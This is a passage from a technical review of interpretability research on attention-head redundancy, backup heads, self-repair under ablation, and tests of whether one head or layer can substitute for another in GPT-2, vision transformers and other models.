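| L0H1, L0H2 | 0.92 | 1.51 | 0.73 | 0.73 | −1.51 |
| L1H3, L1H0 | 0.95 | 1.50 | 0.74 | 0.74 | −1.50 |
| L1H3, L1H1 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 0.64 | 0.64 | −1.50 |
| L1H0, L1H1 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.64 | −0.74 |
| L0H1, L1H3 | 0.07 | 1.51 | 1.50 | 2.57 | −0.44 |
| L1H3, L0H2 | 0.11 | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.25 | +0.02 |

Removing L0H1 alone does twice as much damage as removing both L0H1 and L0H2, so these numbers are not evidence that the two heads are redundant. If L0H2 could compensate for L0H1, removing L0H1 would do little damage unless L0H2 were removed too.

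The pairs within a layer do not fit the chain model either. Heads in the same layer cannot feed each other, though a later component might need both. Removing both would then do at least as much damage as removing the stronger one. But in all four pairs, removing both does almost exactly as much damage as removing the weaker head alone. A software error may have caused the second removal in a layer to cancel the first. Until someone checks this, it seems best not to draw conclusions from these four interactions.

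The pairs from different layers make more sense as chains, in which the later head depends on the earlier one's output. L0H1 has interactions of −0.31 to −0.44 with the three layer-1 heads. In a separate experiment, Rai and Ganguly changed one head's output and measured how much the outputs of later heads changed. L0H1 had the strongest influence on the layer-1 heads. L0H2 influenced them less, and its interactions with them are closer to zero.

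The high cosines are also weak evidence of duplication, because they compare average outputs. L0H1 tends to attend to pairs of particles with a low combined mass (correlation −0.43), and L0H2 to pairs with a high combined mass (+0.50). Their outputs may share a large constant part while the parts that vary from jet to jet carry different information.

Another experiment in the same study gives better evidence of overlap. The researchers kept only six of the 16 heads and measured the AUC, here the chance that a random top-quark jet scores higher than a random jet of the other kind. The six important heads reached an AUC of 0.95, and 8 of 200 random sets of six did at least as well. The model can evidently do its task with several different sets of heads, but this does not show that any two heads are copies of each other.

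### Positive interactions in GPT-2 small

The best-documented backups belong to the circuit that completes the "Mary and John" sentences with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to 26 heads. Early heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Middle-layer heads pass this information on, steering the attention of three later heads, the name-movers, away from "John" and towards "Mary". The name-movers copy the name they attend to into the output.

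To check whether they had missed any name-movers, the researchers replaced the outputs of the three they had found with averages. The margin between the two names fell by only 5%. They then looked for heads that had begun to contribute directly to the answer, and called the eight strongest "backup name-movers".

Gong and colleagues repeated the removals with outputs set to zero and slightly different sentences, for which the original margin is 2.57:

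| Heads removed | Sum of damages from removing each head alone | Damage from removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the single removals. Treating each group as one unit gives an interaction of 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72, which suggests that either group can perform much of the task without the other. By contrast, removing a random set of eleven heads has roughly additive effects. About half of the margin remains after all eleven are removed, so other parts of the model must contribute too.

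Removing the three name-movers together does slightly less damage than the sum of their individual removals, so they show no positive interaction. This is probably because the backups respond whichever name-movers are missing. Testing only pairs of name-movers would therefore suggest that nothing in the model duplicates their function, since a joint removal can reveal a backup only if the backup is among the heads removed.

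The backups don't all behave the same way in the intact model. Wang and colleagues found that four closely resemble name-movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the first "John", and one seems to track the subjects of clauses.

The backups also account for only part of the repair. In the intact model, the name-movers directly contribute 2.52 to the margin, the backups 0.57 and the remaining 133 heads −0.77. When Gong and colleagues removed the name-movers, the backups' contribution rose to 1.68 and that of the remaining heads to 0.39. The remaining heads made up for slightly more of the loss than the backups did.

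Much of that change probably comes from heads that normally lower the answer's logit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied two such "negative heads" in GPT-2 small, which lower the logit of a name that the model is already about to predict. Without the name-movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so these heads lower its logit less. The two heads account for 39% of the compensation by later heads.

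Weaker suppression can also produce a positive interaction. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes a component that adds 1 to a logit and a later one that subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the first lowers the logit by 0.3, removing the second raises it by 0.7, and removing both lowers it by 0.3. The interaction is 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.7 = +0.7, but the suppressor cannot replace the first component. Removing only the first component distinguishes the two cases, because a backup's own effect then grows while a suppressor's shrinks.

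### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues turned this into a method for finding backups, called conditional co-ablation. A researcher supplies a set $S$ of primary heads, such as the three name-movers. The method then measures the effect of removing another head $u$ twice, once with $S$ in place and once without it:

$$\delta_u=z_0-z_{u},\qquad \delta_{u|S}=z_S-z_{S,u}.$$

Here $z$ is the list of logits for all possible next tokens, and its subscript shows which heads are missing, with 0 for the intact model. The size of a change $v$ is its variance over the vocabulary, with each token $i$ weighted by the probability $p_i$ that the intact model gives it:

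$$\mathcal{E}(v)=\text{average over texts of }\sum_i p_i\,(v_i-\bar v)^2,\qquad \bar v=\sum_i p_i v_i.$$

Subtracting $\bar v$ ignores changes that raise or lower all logits equally, which don't affect the predictions. For small changes, $\mathcal{E}$ is about twice the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. The head's score is the growth in its effect:

$$\mathrm{score}(u)=\mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S})-\mathcal{E}(\delta_u).$$

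If $S$ contains a single head, $\delta_{u|S}-\delta_u$ is the pairwise interaction, calculated for each logit rather than for a single measure of damage. For a larger $S$, it is the sum of the interactions of $u$ with every combination of heads in $S$. The score is positive for a backup that becomes active and negative for a suppressor that has nothing left to suppress.

The researchers' proof that backups can be undetectable in the intact model uses a simple example. Suppose a model's output is

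$$q+(1-q)\,b,$$

where $q$ is 1 if the primary heads are present and 0 if they are missing, and $b$ is the activation of a backup, equal to 1 unless someone removes it. Another head $n$ also has an activation of 1 but does not affect the output at all. In the intact model, the output is 1 whatever the value of $b$. Removing the backup does nothing, and the output's derivative with respect to $b$ is $1-q=0$. The same is true of $n$.

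Any score based only on a head's activation, its derivative and the effect of removing it alone must therefore rate the two heads equally. Once the primary heads are removed, the output equals $b$, so removing the backup destroys the answer, while removing $n$ still has no effect. This shows that perfectly dormant backups are possible, but not that they are common. Real backups have small effects in the intact model.

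Gong and colleagues used several methods to rank the 141 heads of GPT-2 small other than the name-movers. A ranking's AUC is the chance that a random documented backup ranks above a random other head, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head once the name-movers are gone | 0.758 |
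| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The main gain comes from comparing each head's effect before and after removing the name-movers. Measuring effects only after the removal doesn't separate newly active heads from heads that mattered all along. The same before-and-after difference in a gradient-based score gave 0.938, so the exact measure of effect matters little.

Only eight of the 141 heads are documented backups, so even with an AUC of 0.941, the ranking places many other heads near the top. The top eight places contained four of the backups, and the top 20 contained about six. Some of the other high-ranking heads may also take part in the backup response, though earlier work did not label them. When the researchers removed the name-movers but held the top eight heads at their original outputs, so that those heads could not respond, the margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57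 when they held the eight documented backups instead.

The test is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name-movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built another reference set without removing any heads. It contains five heads that attend to the right name and can copy names but contribute little to the answer. Conditional co-ablation found these with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single removals. Single removals scored low partly because the researchers had chosen heads with weak contributions.

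As a further control, the researchers tested whether any comparable disruption would activate the backups. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 closest to the name-movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall effect on the predictions. Removing these sets instead of the name-movers gave an average AUC of only 0.40 on new sentences. The backups thus seem to respond specifically to the loss of the name-movers.

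Evidence from other models is weaker, because nobody has labelled their backups. In eight models with up to 8 billion parameters, Gong and colleagues removed four induction heads along with ten more heads, chosen by each method in turn. Removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing random ones in all eight models, by factors of 1.9 to 22. But choosing the ten heads with the largest single effects did more damage than conditional co-ablation in three of the eight, and one gradient-based score had a slightly higher average across model families. Removing heads that were important from the start also causes damage, so this test cannot show that the method found backups.

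### What similarity measures can detect

Measuring what heads contribute in the intact model can miss a functional duplicate. One documented backup, head 6 in layer 10, directly adds only 0.07 to the margin while the name-movers are present, but 0.21 after they are removed. Comparing its output with theirs on ordinary runs would therefore understate how well it can fill in for them. To measure the similarity that matters for replacement, researchers would need to record the backup's output after removing the name-movers.

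But backups can still resemble the main heads in other ways. In the intact model, the documented backups give the right name an average attention weight of 0.19, compared with 0.03 for other heads. Ranking heads by this weight alone finds the backups with an AUC of 0.96, and ranking them by how closely their output lengths correlate with those of the name-movers gives 0.93. Yamagiwa and colleagues' comparisons of model weights agree in part, since the backups had similar query and key subspaces but not similar output subspaces.

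This does not contradict the proof, which covers information about each head separately. Measuring attention to the right name requires knowledge of the task, and measuring correlation with the name-movers requires comparing heads with one another.

Such similarities can suggest candidates, but they don't show which heads will take over. Gong and colleagues removed the name-movers together with the eight heads whose output lengths best tracked theirs. They then compared the resulting margins with those after removing the name-movers and the documented backups. The average difference was 1.79, compared with 0.99 for heads chosen by conditional co-ablation and 1.24 for random heads. So a measure can rank most backups highly even though its top-ranked heads, as a set, reproduce the backups' joint effect no better than random heads do.

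### Repair by rescaling

Some apparent repair involves no backup. Before a model turns the residual stream into logits, layer normalisation divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. If a head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, removing it shortens the stream, so normalisation scales up everything that remains. This differs from an experiment that deliberately scales up one chosen replacement head.

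Rushing and Nanda derive the size of this effect for a head with no later components to respond to it. If $s'$ is the value after the removal and $d$ is what the head directly contributed to the right token's logit, the logit changes by about

$$\left(\frac{s}{s'}-1\right)\mathrm{logit}-\frac{s}{s'}\,d.$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and the ratio $s/s'$ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so rescaling alone offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss. Across several models, the researchers estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on the tokens where the head matters most. They consider this estimate rough because repair varies greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeds the original loss.

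Rescaling can also make an interaction positive. Suppose two heads each add a vector of length 1 in the direction of the right answer, and the rest of the stream is a perpendicular vector of length 1. Dividing by the stream's length gives the answer a strength of $2/\sqrt5=0.89$ with both heads, $1/\sqrt2=0.71$ with one and 0 with neither. The interaction is about +0.52, even though neither head changes its output when the other is removed.

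However, this rescaling is a poor explanation for the repair in the "Mary" circuit. The name-movers directly supply 2.52 of the margin of 2.57, so removing them would leave only about 0.05 if nothing else responded. Rescaling multiplies that remainder, and no plausible factor would raise it to the observed 2.29. Normalisation in earlier layers could still alter the behaviour of later heads, so Gong and colleagues repeated their experiment with every normalisation factor fixed at its original value. The backups kept about 81% of their growth, and the AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983 because other heads grew less.

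### Whether repair is an artefact of ablation

A broader objection is that removing a head can put a model into a state that no text would produce. Rushing and Nanda point out that models aren't trained on such states, so some apparent repair may be an accidental side effect. They advise against setting outputs to zero because this distorts the norm of the residual stream most.

Conditional co-ablation found the backups in GPT-2 small about equally well whichever replacement Gong and colleagues used for the heads' outputs. The AUC was 0.974 with each output's average, 0.961 with an output taken from elsewhere in the texts, and 0.963 with random numbers of a similar size. This answers only part of the objection, because a replacement that looks normal by itself can still be inconsistent with the other things the model has computed about the sentence.

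Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout led training to produce backups for a failure that never happens in normal use. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. When they removed a whole attention layer in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit, partly through stronger attention outputs and partly through weaker suppression by feed-forward layers. Dropout is therefore not necessary for repair, though it may still have encouraged backups in GPT-2 small.

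Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can do the same task, and that the first to do it leaves a signal that stops later heads from repeating it. Removing the early head also removes the signal. In line with this, McDougall and colleagues found from the weights that backups attend less to a name once the name-movers have copied it. This explanation may not apply to every kind of head, since Rushing and Nanda had the impression that other components do not make up for missing induction or previous-token heads.

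They also observed the backup name-movers copying names on more general text, with no heads removed. These heads are dormant only on sentences where the name-movers act first. If the backup heads are regularly useful on other text, that would explain why training produced them, independent of ablation.

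## Putting one head in the place of another

To test whether one head can perform another's function, researchers can substitute it for the other and measure how much the model's predictions change. In a *replacement*, a copy of one head overwrites another, so the overwritten head no longer contributes. In an *exchange*, two heads swap positions and both still run.

### Replacement and exchange

Replacing one head with another in the same layer can show whether the two are similar, but exchanging them cannot. An exchange only changes the order of two terms in the layer's sum, so the predictions stay the same even if the heads have nothing in common.

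In models with grouped-query attention, swapping only the query and output weights of two heads from different groups leaves each head with the other's keys and values. The predictions may then change a lot even if the two heads compute exactly the same function, because they can use different internal coordinates.

Between layers, exchange tests whether the order matters, and replacement tests whether the layers do the same thing. Suppose one layer adds a vector $a$ to the residual stream and the next adds $b$, whatever their inputs. Exchanging the layers leaves the total at $a+b$. Copying the first over the second gives $2a$, which is harmless only if $a$ and $b$ are nearly equal. A layer that does almost nothing can be exchanged with an active neighbour with little effect, though neither can replace the other.

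### Scoring a substitute

In *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, Chen and colleagues score replacements within a layer by a measure they call Conditional Functional Substitutability. To test whether head $j$ can replace head $i$ on one input, they take four steps:

1. They run the intact model and record its predictions.
2. They switch head $i$ off and measure the damage $D_i^{\text{drop}}$, the KL divergence between the original predictions and the new ones. They skip cases where it is below 0.00001.
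3. With head $i$ still off, they multiply the output of head $j$ by a factor $\alpha$ and look for the factor that brings the predictions closest to the original. The damage that remains is $D_{i\to j}^{*}$.
4. They compute the share of the damage that head $j$ has undone:

$$S_{i\to j}=1-\frac{D_{i\to j}^{*}}{D_i^{\text{drop}}}.$$

A score of 1 means that head $j$ fully makes up for the loss, and 0 means that no factor works better than leaving head $j$ alone.

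A factor of 2 is the same as putting a copy of head $j$ in the slot of head $i$. If $c_k$ is the output of head $k$, the layer's total becomes

$$\sum_{k\neq i,j}c_k+2c_j=\sum_{k\neq i,j}c_k+c_j+c_j,$$

and the second $c_j$ is exactly what the copy would add. Other factors correspond to a stronger or weaker copy.

Suppose an image classifier chooses between cat, dog and bird, and its logits are the sum of two heads' outputs. Head $i$ adds 2 to the "cat" logit, and head $j$ adds 1 to both the "cat" and "dog" logits.

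| Setting | Logits | Probabilities | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads on | 3, 1, 0 | 84%, 11%, 4% | 0 |
| Head $i$ off | 1, 1, 0 | 42%, 42%, 16% | 0.380 |
| Head $i$ off, head $j$ doubled | 2, 2, 0 | 47%, 47%, 6% | 0.318 |
| Head $i$ off, head $j$ times 2.43 | 2.43, 2.43, 0 | 48%, 48%, 4% | 0.314 |

The best factor is 2.43, which gives a score of 1 − 0.314/0.380, or about 0.17. Head $j$ can restore "bird" to its original probability, but its output cannot distinguish "cat" from "dog".

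In the other direction, switching off head $j$ causes only 0.0277 of damage. Multiplying head $i$ by 1.19 reduces this to 0.0173, for a score of 0.37, so head $i$ is the better substitute. The scores don't reflect the size of the original damage, which was about 14 times as large from switching off head $i$ as from switching off head $j$.

### Similarity scores against substitutability

Chen and colleagues then tested whether conventional similarity measures pick out good substitutes. They removed each of six heads per layer in turn from a 12-layer vision transformer and repeated this for 12 images, which gave 864 cases. In each case they ranked five candidate substitutes by their scores and again by each conventional measure, then correlated the two rankings. They excluded three cases because one of the rankings was constant.

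| What ranks the candidates | Average rank correlation with substitutability |
|---|---|
| Importance of the candidate, estimated from gradients | 0.239 |
| Similarity of attention patterns | 0.018 |
| Cosine between outputs | 0.009 |
| Distance between outputs | 0.000 |
| Cosine between weights | −0.005 |
| Length of the candidate's output | −0.013 |

None of the similarity measures did noticeably better than a random order. If the order is random, a single correlation over five candidates has a standard deviation of 0.5, but an average over 861 independent cases would have a standard error of only 0.017. The cases are not independent, since the same heads recur in all 12 images. Even if only the 72 removed heads counted as separate observations, though, the standard error would be about 0.06, so there is almost certainly no strong relation in this model that these measures could detect.

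The five candidates may have been all the other heads in the layer, which would also make their small number less of a limitation. The counts fit a model with six heads per layer, such as DeiT-S, a small vision transformer that the researchers use elsewhere in the paper. If the model had more heads per layer, the five were only a sample, and a true duplicate could have been missing from it.

The result for weights has a simpler explanation. The measure joins each head's raw query, key, value and output weights into one long list and takes the cosine between two heads' lists. This cosine depends on the heads' internal coordinates, so its failure is not evidence about measures that don't depend on them, such as the projection kernel.

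Importance worked best, perhaps because a head with a strong effect on the predictions can undo more damage within a limited range of factors. The length of the head's output didn't help, so its effect on later layers seems to be what matters.

A further experiment on DeiT-S supports this. The researchers trained small models to predict substitutability from different kinds of information. Predictions from the heads' outputs had a rank correlation of 0.28 with the true scores, so outputs contain some information that a plain cosine doesn't capture. But predictions from the vectors entering the layer did almost as well, at 0.26. Predictions from gradients, which measure how sensitive DeiT-S's final predictions are to each head, reached 0.47.

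### Substitutes that change with the input

The best substitute for a head varied greatly from image to image. Five candidates were compared on 32 images, and the one that was most often best was typically best on only 31% of them. If the best candidate were picked at random for each image, that figure would be about 29%. Nearly every candidate was best on at least one image.

The best substitute for a head varies between images, and this variation is not measurement noise. The best substitute stayed the same in 83% of cases after a mild change in an image's colours, and in 50% after a horizontal flip. Between different images, it was the same in 17% of cases, slightly below the 20% expected by chance. The complete tables of scores still had a correlation of 0.33 between images, so some features, such as which heads are easy to replace at all, are more stable than the choice of best substitute.

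A measure that gives each pair of heads one fixed value, such as the cosine between their weights, cannot predict a ranking that changes with almost every image. Averaging the scores over many images first would test such a measure more fairly, and would be closer to what someone needs in order to delete a head permanently.

The result also depended, to a lesser extent, on which head replaced the other. Chen and colleagues compared the scores for the two directions in each pair of heads and found a median difference of 0.08. The difference exceeded 0.18 in a quarter of pairs. In 4% of pairs, one head undid more than a tenth of the damage from losing the other, while the reverse replacement undid none. A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it would not reveal this asymmetry, but such pairs are too rare to explain correlations near zero.

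### What the fitted factor can hide

The researchers fitted $\alpha$ separately for each image, using the intact model's predictions as the target. A comparison of fixed and fitted choices shows how much this contributes:

| Substitute | Factor | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Not adapted to the image | 0.0015 |
| Best for each image | Not adapted to the image | 0.121 |
| Fixed | Best for each image | 0.219 |
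| Random, or chosen by output distance or importance | Best for each image | 0.20 to 0.26 |
| Best for each image | Best for each image | 0.370 |

A fixed substitute without a fitted factor undid almost none of the damage. With a fitted factor, even a substitute chosen without using the scores undid about a fifth of it. More than half of the best result therefore seems to come from fitting that factor to the known answer.

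A rough calculation shows why. Let $u$ and $v$ be what heads $i$ and $j$ contribute to the final logits, and let a vector's squared length be the probability-weighted variance from conditional co-ablation, which is about twice the KL divergence for small changes. If later layers respond linearly, the damage with head $i$ off and head $j$ multiplied by $\alpha$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|u-(\alpha-1)v\|^2.$$

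Choosing the best $\alpha$ gives

$$S_{i\to j}\approx\cos^2(u,v),$$

provided the best factor lies within the permitted range. The approximation is probably reasonable here, since removing one head changed the predictions by a KL divergence of only 0.0115 on average.

The square makes opposite effects count as much as matching ones. Suppose head $i$ raises the margin between two answers by 1 and head $j$ lowers it by 1. After head $i$ is removed, switching off head $j$ as well restores the margin exactly. The score is 1, although head $j$ has not replaced anything. In the experiments on model size and training, the appendix gives a range of 0 to 3 for the factor, which allows head $j$ to be switched off. It does not give the range for the comparison with similarity measures.

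If the same range applied there, it could partly explain why output cosine failed. A cosine of −0.9 ranks a candidate last, but the score can rank the same candidate near the top. Repeating the comparison with the absolute value of the cosine, or with factors above 1 only, would show how much this matters.

Substitutes also look better when only a few answers are plausible. If an image could be either of two dog breeds, the predictions vary along a single line, and almost any head with enough influence on the margin between the breeds can restore them. More generally, if $u$ and $v$ pointed in random directions in five dimensions, a single candidate would score 0.20 on average and the best of five about 0.48. The reported best-of-five score of 0.37 is therefore weak evidence that any of the candidates shared a function with the missing head.

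The random substitute is the closest thing to a control in the paper. Two other controls would be more informative. The first would replace the missing head's output with its average. A head's output may contain a large part that hardly varies, so a substitute could score well just by restoring that part. The second would add a random vector with its own fitted factor, to show how much a single adjustable number achieves without any head.

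A separate problem is that a backup can hide part of the damage in the denominator, as Tan and colleagues note. Suppose a backup in a later layer undoes 90% of the damage. The score then describes only the remaining 10%, and a candidate that repairs none of it scores 0, even though the model can easily do without the original head.

### Removing several heads at once

Even if two heads each have a good substitute, the model may not be able to lose both, because they may depend on the same substitute. Chen and colleagues therefore tested every way of keeping 3, 6 or 9 heads in the last layer of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 12 heads per layer. For each of 448 images, they found the subset whose predictions were closest to the intact model's and compared it with the subset that gradient-based importance selects.

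| Heads kept | KL, best subset | KL, most important heads | Same answer as intact model, best subset | Same answer, most important heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.212 | 96.9% | 93.8% |
| 6 | 0.013 | 0.051 | 99.6% | 95.8% |
| 9 | 0.003 | 0.014 | 99.6% | 98.4% |

When the last layer kept only the best three of its twelve heads, the model gave the same answer on 97% of images. But this experiment measures removal rather than substitution, because the researchers did not rescale the remaining heads. They also chose the best subset for each image from 220 or 924 possibilities after seeing the predictions, which favored a high score. Even when they chose three heads by importance, 94% of answers stayed the same, so the last layer probably has little influence on most answers.

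The researchers also trained a small network to choose the subset from the layer's input alone. With six heads kept, it reached a KL divergence of 0.028, about halfway between the two methods in the table, so some of the advantage is available without access to the answer. However, they trained the network partly on the measured effects of removing whole groups of heads, so its success does not depend on the pairwise scores alone.

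### Substitutability in larger models

The paper also measures substitutability in language models but does not compare it to similarity. The table gives the average score of the best substitute when all heads are available and when only two are.

| Models | Best of all candidates | Best of two candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, Tiny to Large | 0.34 to 0.60 | 0.34 to 0.37 |
| BERT, Tiny to Large | 0.01 to 0.18 | 0.01 to 0.07 |
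| Qwen2.5, 1.5 to 14 billion parameters | 0.27 to 0.44 | 0.16 to 0.27 |

Heads in larger models had better substitutes, partly because there were more heads to choose from. When the number of candidates is fixed at two, most of the improvement with size disappears in the vision transformers, but much of it remains in Qwen2.5. The language results come from only 32 texts per model, and all the scores benefit from a fitted factor.

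Chen and colleagues also trained three GPT-2-style models with the same number of parameters but 6, 12 or 24 heads per layer. The best substitute's score rose from 0.20 with 6 heads to 0.26 with 24. With only two candidates, the scores were 0.141 and 0.137, so the improvement came from having more candidates, not from individual heads becoming better substitutes. The model's loss also rose slightly, from 3.571 to 3.578. Chen and colleagues associate lower substitutability with better performance, but note that changing the number of heads has other effects.

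Widening a model from 12 to 18 heads per layer had a similar effect, raising the score from 0.21 to 0.25. Adding six layers to the same 12-layer model left the score almost unchanged. In a vision transformer, the relations between heads kept changing during training, and in layer 11 the pattern of substitution was further from its final form halfway through training than a quarter of the way through.

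### Replacing attention patterns in language models

One replacement experiment on language models gave a more favourable result for pattern similarity. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write short Python programs that predict a head's attention pattern from the text alone. They then replaced heads' attention patterns with the programs' predictions in GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Each head kept its own values and output projection.

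They scored a program by dividing the attention that the two patterns have in common by the attention that either pattern covers. If $T$ is the total variation averaged over rows, this equals

$$\frac{1-T}{1+T}.$$

The paper's main text gives an average score of 0.69 for the best programs for GPT-2 small, while an appendix gives 0.61. These scores imply that the programs put 18% to 24% of the attention in the wrong place. For 96% of the model's heads, the best program was written for a different head.

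Perplexity rose less when the program replacing a head matched its attention pattern more closely. Replacing a quarter of the heads, starting with the best matches, raised perplexity by 16% on average in the best case. Using programs from the wrong category, such as a program for grammatical relations in a head that mostly attends to the first token, raised perplexity by more than 1,000% after only 5–10% of heads were replaced. Setting the heads' outputs to zero raised perplexity less than using the wrong programs but, in two of the three models, more than using the right ones.

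These results are compatible with the near-zero correlation in the vision transformer. Hayes and colleagues compared different heads, each with its own best program, whereas Chen and colleagues compared different substitutes for the same head. Many of the heads that programs matched best attend mainly to the first token, and Hayes and colleagues suggest that these heads contribute little to the model. In TinyLlama, deleting such heads did no more harm than replacing them with programs until about a quarter were gone. A correlation across heads can therefore arise because the heads that programs match best also matter least.

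The wrong-category control is better evidence that the pattern itself matters, since the same heads were replaced in both conditions. But it shows only that a badly wrong pattern is worse than a good one. To test whether small differences in similarity identify the better of two plausible substitutes, one could insert several programs into the same head and compare the share of the damage from deleting the head that each program undoes.

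### Replacing and exchanging whole layers

In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) applied both replacement and exchange to whole layers, including their feed-forward parts. For each pair of layers, he measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the change. For replacement, he tried both directions and kept the larger divergence. He then used each measure to choose layers to remove and recorded the increase in perplexity. Among the measures he used for comparison was CKA, computed on the layers' output vectors.

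| How the layers were chosen | Qwen3-8B, one removed | Qwen3-8B, three removed | Llama-3.1-8B, one removed | Llama-3.1-8B, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | 2.5% | 10.2% | 9.2% | 40.3% |
| Random | 6.6% | 17.2% | 20.2% | 40.4% |
| CKA | 9.6% | 24.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Replacement | 11.2% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 39.1% |

In Qwen3-8B, removing the layer that CKA selected did more damage than removing a random one, and almost four times as much as removing the layer that exchange selected. This is a striking failure for a similarity score, but it concerns one layer in one model, and the random control was also a single layer. Over all layers of Qwen3-8B, CKA was somewhat informative, with a rank correlation of 0.35 with the damage from removal, compared with 0.57 for exchange and 0.78 for replacement. Replacement ranked the layers best overall, but removing its first choice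 did the most damage of the four.

Exchange had no advantage over replacement in Llama-3.1-8B, and with three layers removed, neither did meaningfully better than random choice. The 10.2% increase for Qwen3-8B came from a search limited to a region where exchanges did little harm. When the removed layers had to be spread out, the increase was 15.3%.

Exchange may have worked well in Qwen3-8B because moving a layer that does little has little effect. If so, a low exchange distance identifies dispensable layers rather than duplicates. This would fit the finding that replacement was much more disruptive than exchange. For layers 25 and 26, the KL divergence was 0.056 after an exchange and 0.334 after a replacement.

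Garcia argues that exchange is inherently less disruptive than replacement, because both layers still run, and reports that it was never more disruptive in the models he tested. His own results for smaller models contradict this. In a 152-million-parameter model trained from scratch, the exchange distance was typically 0.35 times the replacement distance for neighbouring layers, but 1.16 times for layers three apart and 1.44 times for layers four apart. A likely reason is that an exchange puts two layers in positions they were not trained in, while a replacement does this to only one, and this matters more the further apart the layers are.

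### Why a replacement needs a deletion baseline

Layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model, were the closest pair in Garcia's replacement test, with a KL divergence of 0.036. By his criteria, they look functionally interchangeable. But a comparison with simply skipping a layer suggests otherwise:

| Change to GPT-2 Medium | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Skip layer 5 | 5.1% |
| Put a copy of layer 4 in its place | 6.6% |
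| Skip layer 4 | 5.6% |
| Put a copy of layer 5 in its place | 5.5% |

Replacing layer 5 with a copy of layer 4 was worse than removing it, and replacing layer 4 with a copy of layer 5 was hardly better than removing it. By the logic of Chen and colleagues' score, neither layer can replace the other at all. The small KL divergence mainly shows that the model does not depend heavily on either layer.

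The distances for this model are also uncertain. For the same pair, the paper lists 0.036 for the worse direction and 0.001 for the average of both. Distances cannot be negative, so the average should be at least 0.018, and at least one of the listed figures must be wrong or mean something else.

The same problem affects the paper's test of single heads. Garcia took five pairs of similar layers in GPT-2 Medium and copied one head at a time from one layer into the other, 80 copies in all. Every copy changed the predictions by a KL divergence of less than 0.005. He concludes that similarity is uniform across heads.

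It seems more likely that all 80 pairs passed because changing any one head has little effect, since the test paired heads by their index, which is arbitrary. The paper does not report what happens when the same heads are deleted. If deleting them also produces values below 0.005, the test gives no evidence about whether one head can replace another.

Results for layers carry over to heads only in part. Experiments on heads also need a deletion baseline, and similarity scores for heads may also disagree with the results of interventions, but the size of the disagreement may differ. A whole layer contains a feed-forward part and 16 or more heads. CKA between layers compares vectors that share most of their content, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Comparing two heads' separate outputs avoids that overlap. Heads in the same layer also receive the same input, so copying one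 over another does not move it to a different depth.

### Moving a head to another layer

A head copied into another layer can fail because it has the wrong function or because its input has changed. Druzhinin (2026), in *Path-Conditioned Attention Mobility*, separated these possibilities by moving heads without replacing any others. He used SegFormer-B5, an image model he trained to mark the people in a photograph. One of its stages has 40 layers and 200 heads. He ran each head in a neighbouring layer instead of its own, then compared the result with keeping the head in place and with deleting it.

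Some useful heads kept part of their function after the move, but others did not, and a moved head was not always better than a newly initialised one. Training the moved head further helped less than training it together with the feed-forward part just before it. SegFormer normalises and condenses the image before computing keys and values, and each layer does this with its own weights. Performance fell sharply when a moved head had to use its new layer's weights for this step.

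Druzhinin gathered 120 heads from 40 layers into 20, preserving each head's own preprocessing. After a short period of further training, the overlap between predicted and true regions was 0.9607, compared with 0.9604 for a model that kept the heads in their original layers and received the same training. The exact layer evidently matters little for these heads once the model has adapted. The GPT-2 Medium test copied only a head's four weight matrices into another layer, without its preprocessing or any further training, so it may underestimate how similar two heads are.

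In language models, a head's effect also depends on the rest of the model. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a point early in training at which models do worse than chance on a task. Its experiment replaces one head's weights at that point with the same head's fully trained weights and leaves everything else unchanged. This closed 35% of the gap to the trained model's performance in a model with 160 million parameters, 68% in one with 410 million and 41% in one with 1 billion. Even though the weights came from the same head, the rest of the model limited what they could achieve.

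The copied head computes its output from the input it receives in the current run. Inserting an output recorded in another run tests whether later layers can use that output, but not whether the head could have produced it.

### What a language-model test would need

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between similarity measures and substitutability on a language model. A good replication would start with pairs of heads for which the expected result is known. If a researcher splits one head into two half-strength copies, each should replace the other perfectly at a factor of 2. A pair like Left and Right should have a pattern similarity of 1 but usually a low substitutability score. If a method cannot distinguish these two kinds of pairs, its results for ordinary heads mean little.

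The factor should be fitted on one set of texts and the substitute scored on another. Using one factor per pair of heads would test whether the substitute works in general, while fitting a factor to every token would mostly test how much adjusting a single number can achieve. Factors below 1 should be excluded or reported separately, so that weakening a head that opposes the replaced one does not count as substitution. All heads in a layer should be candidates, because a sample may miss the only duplicate.

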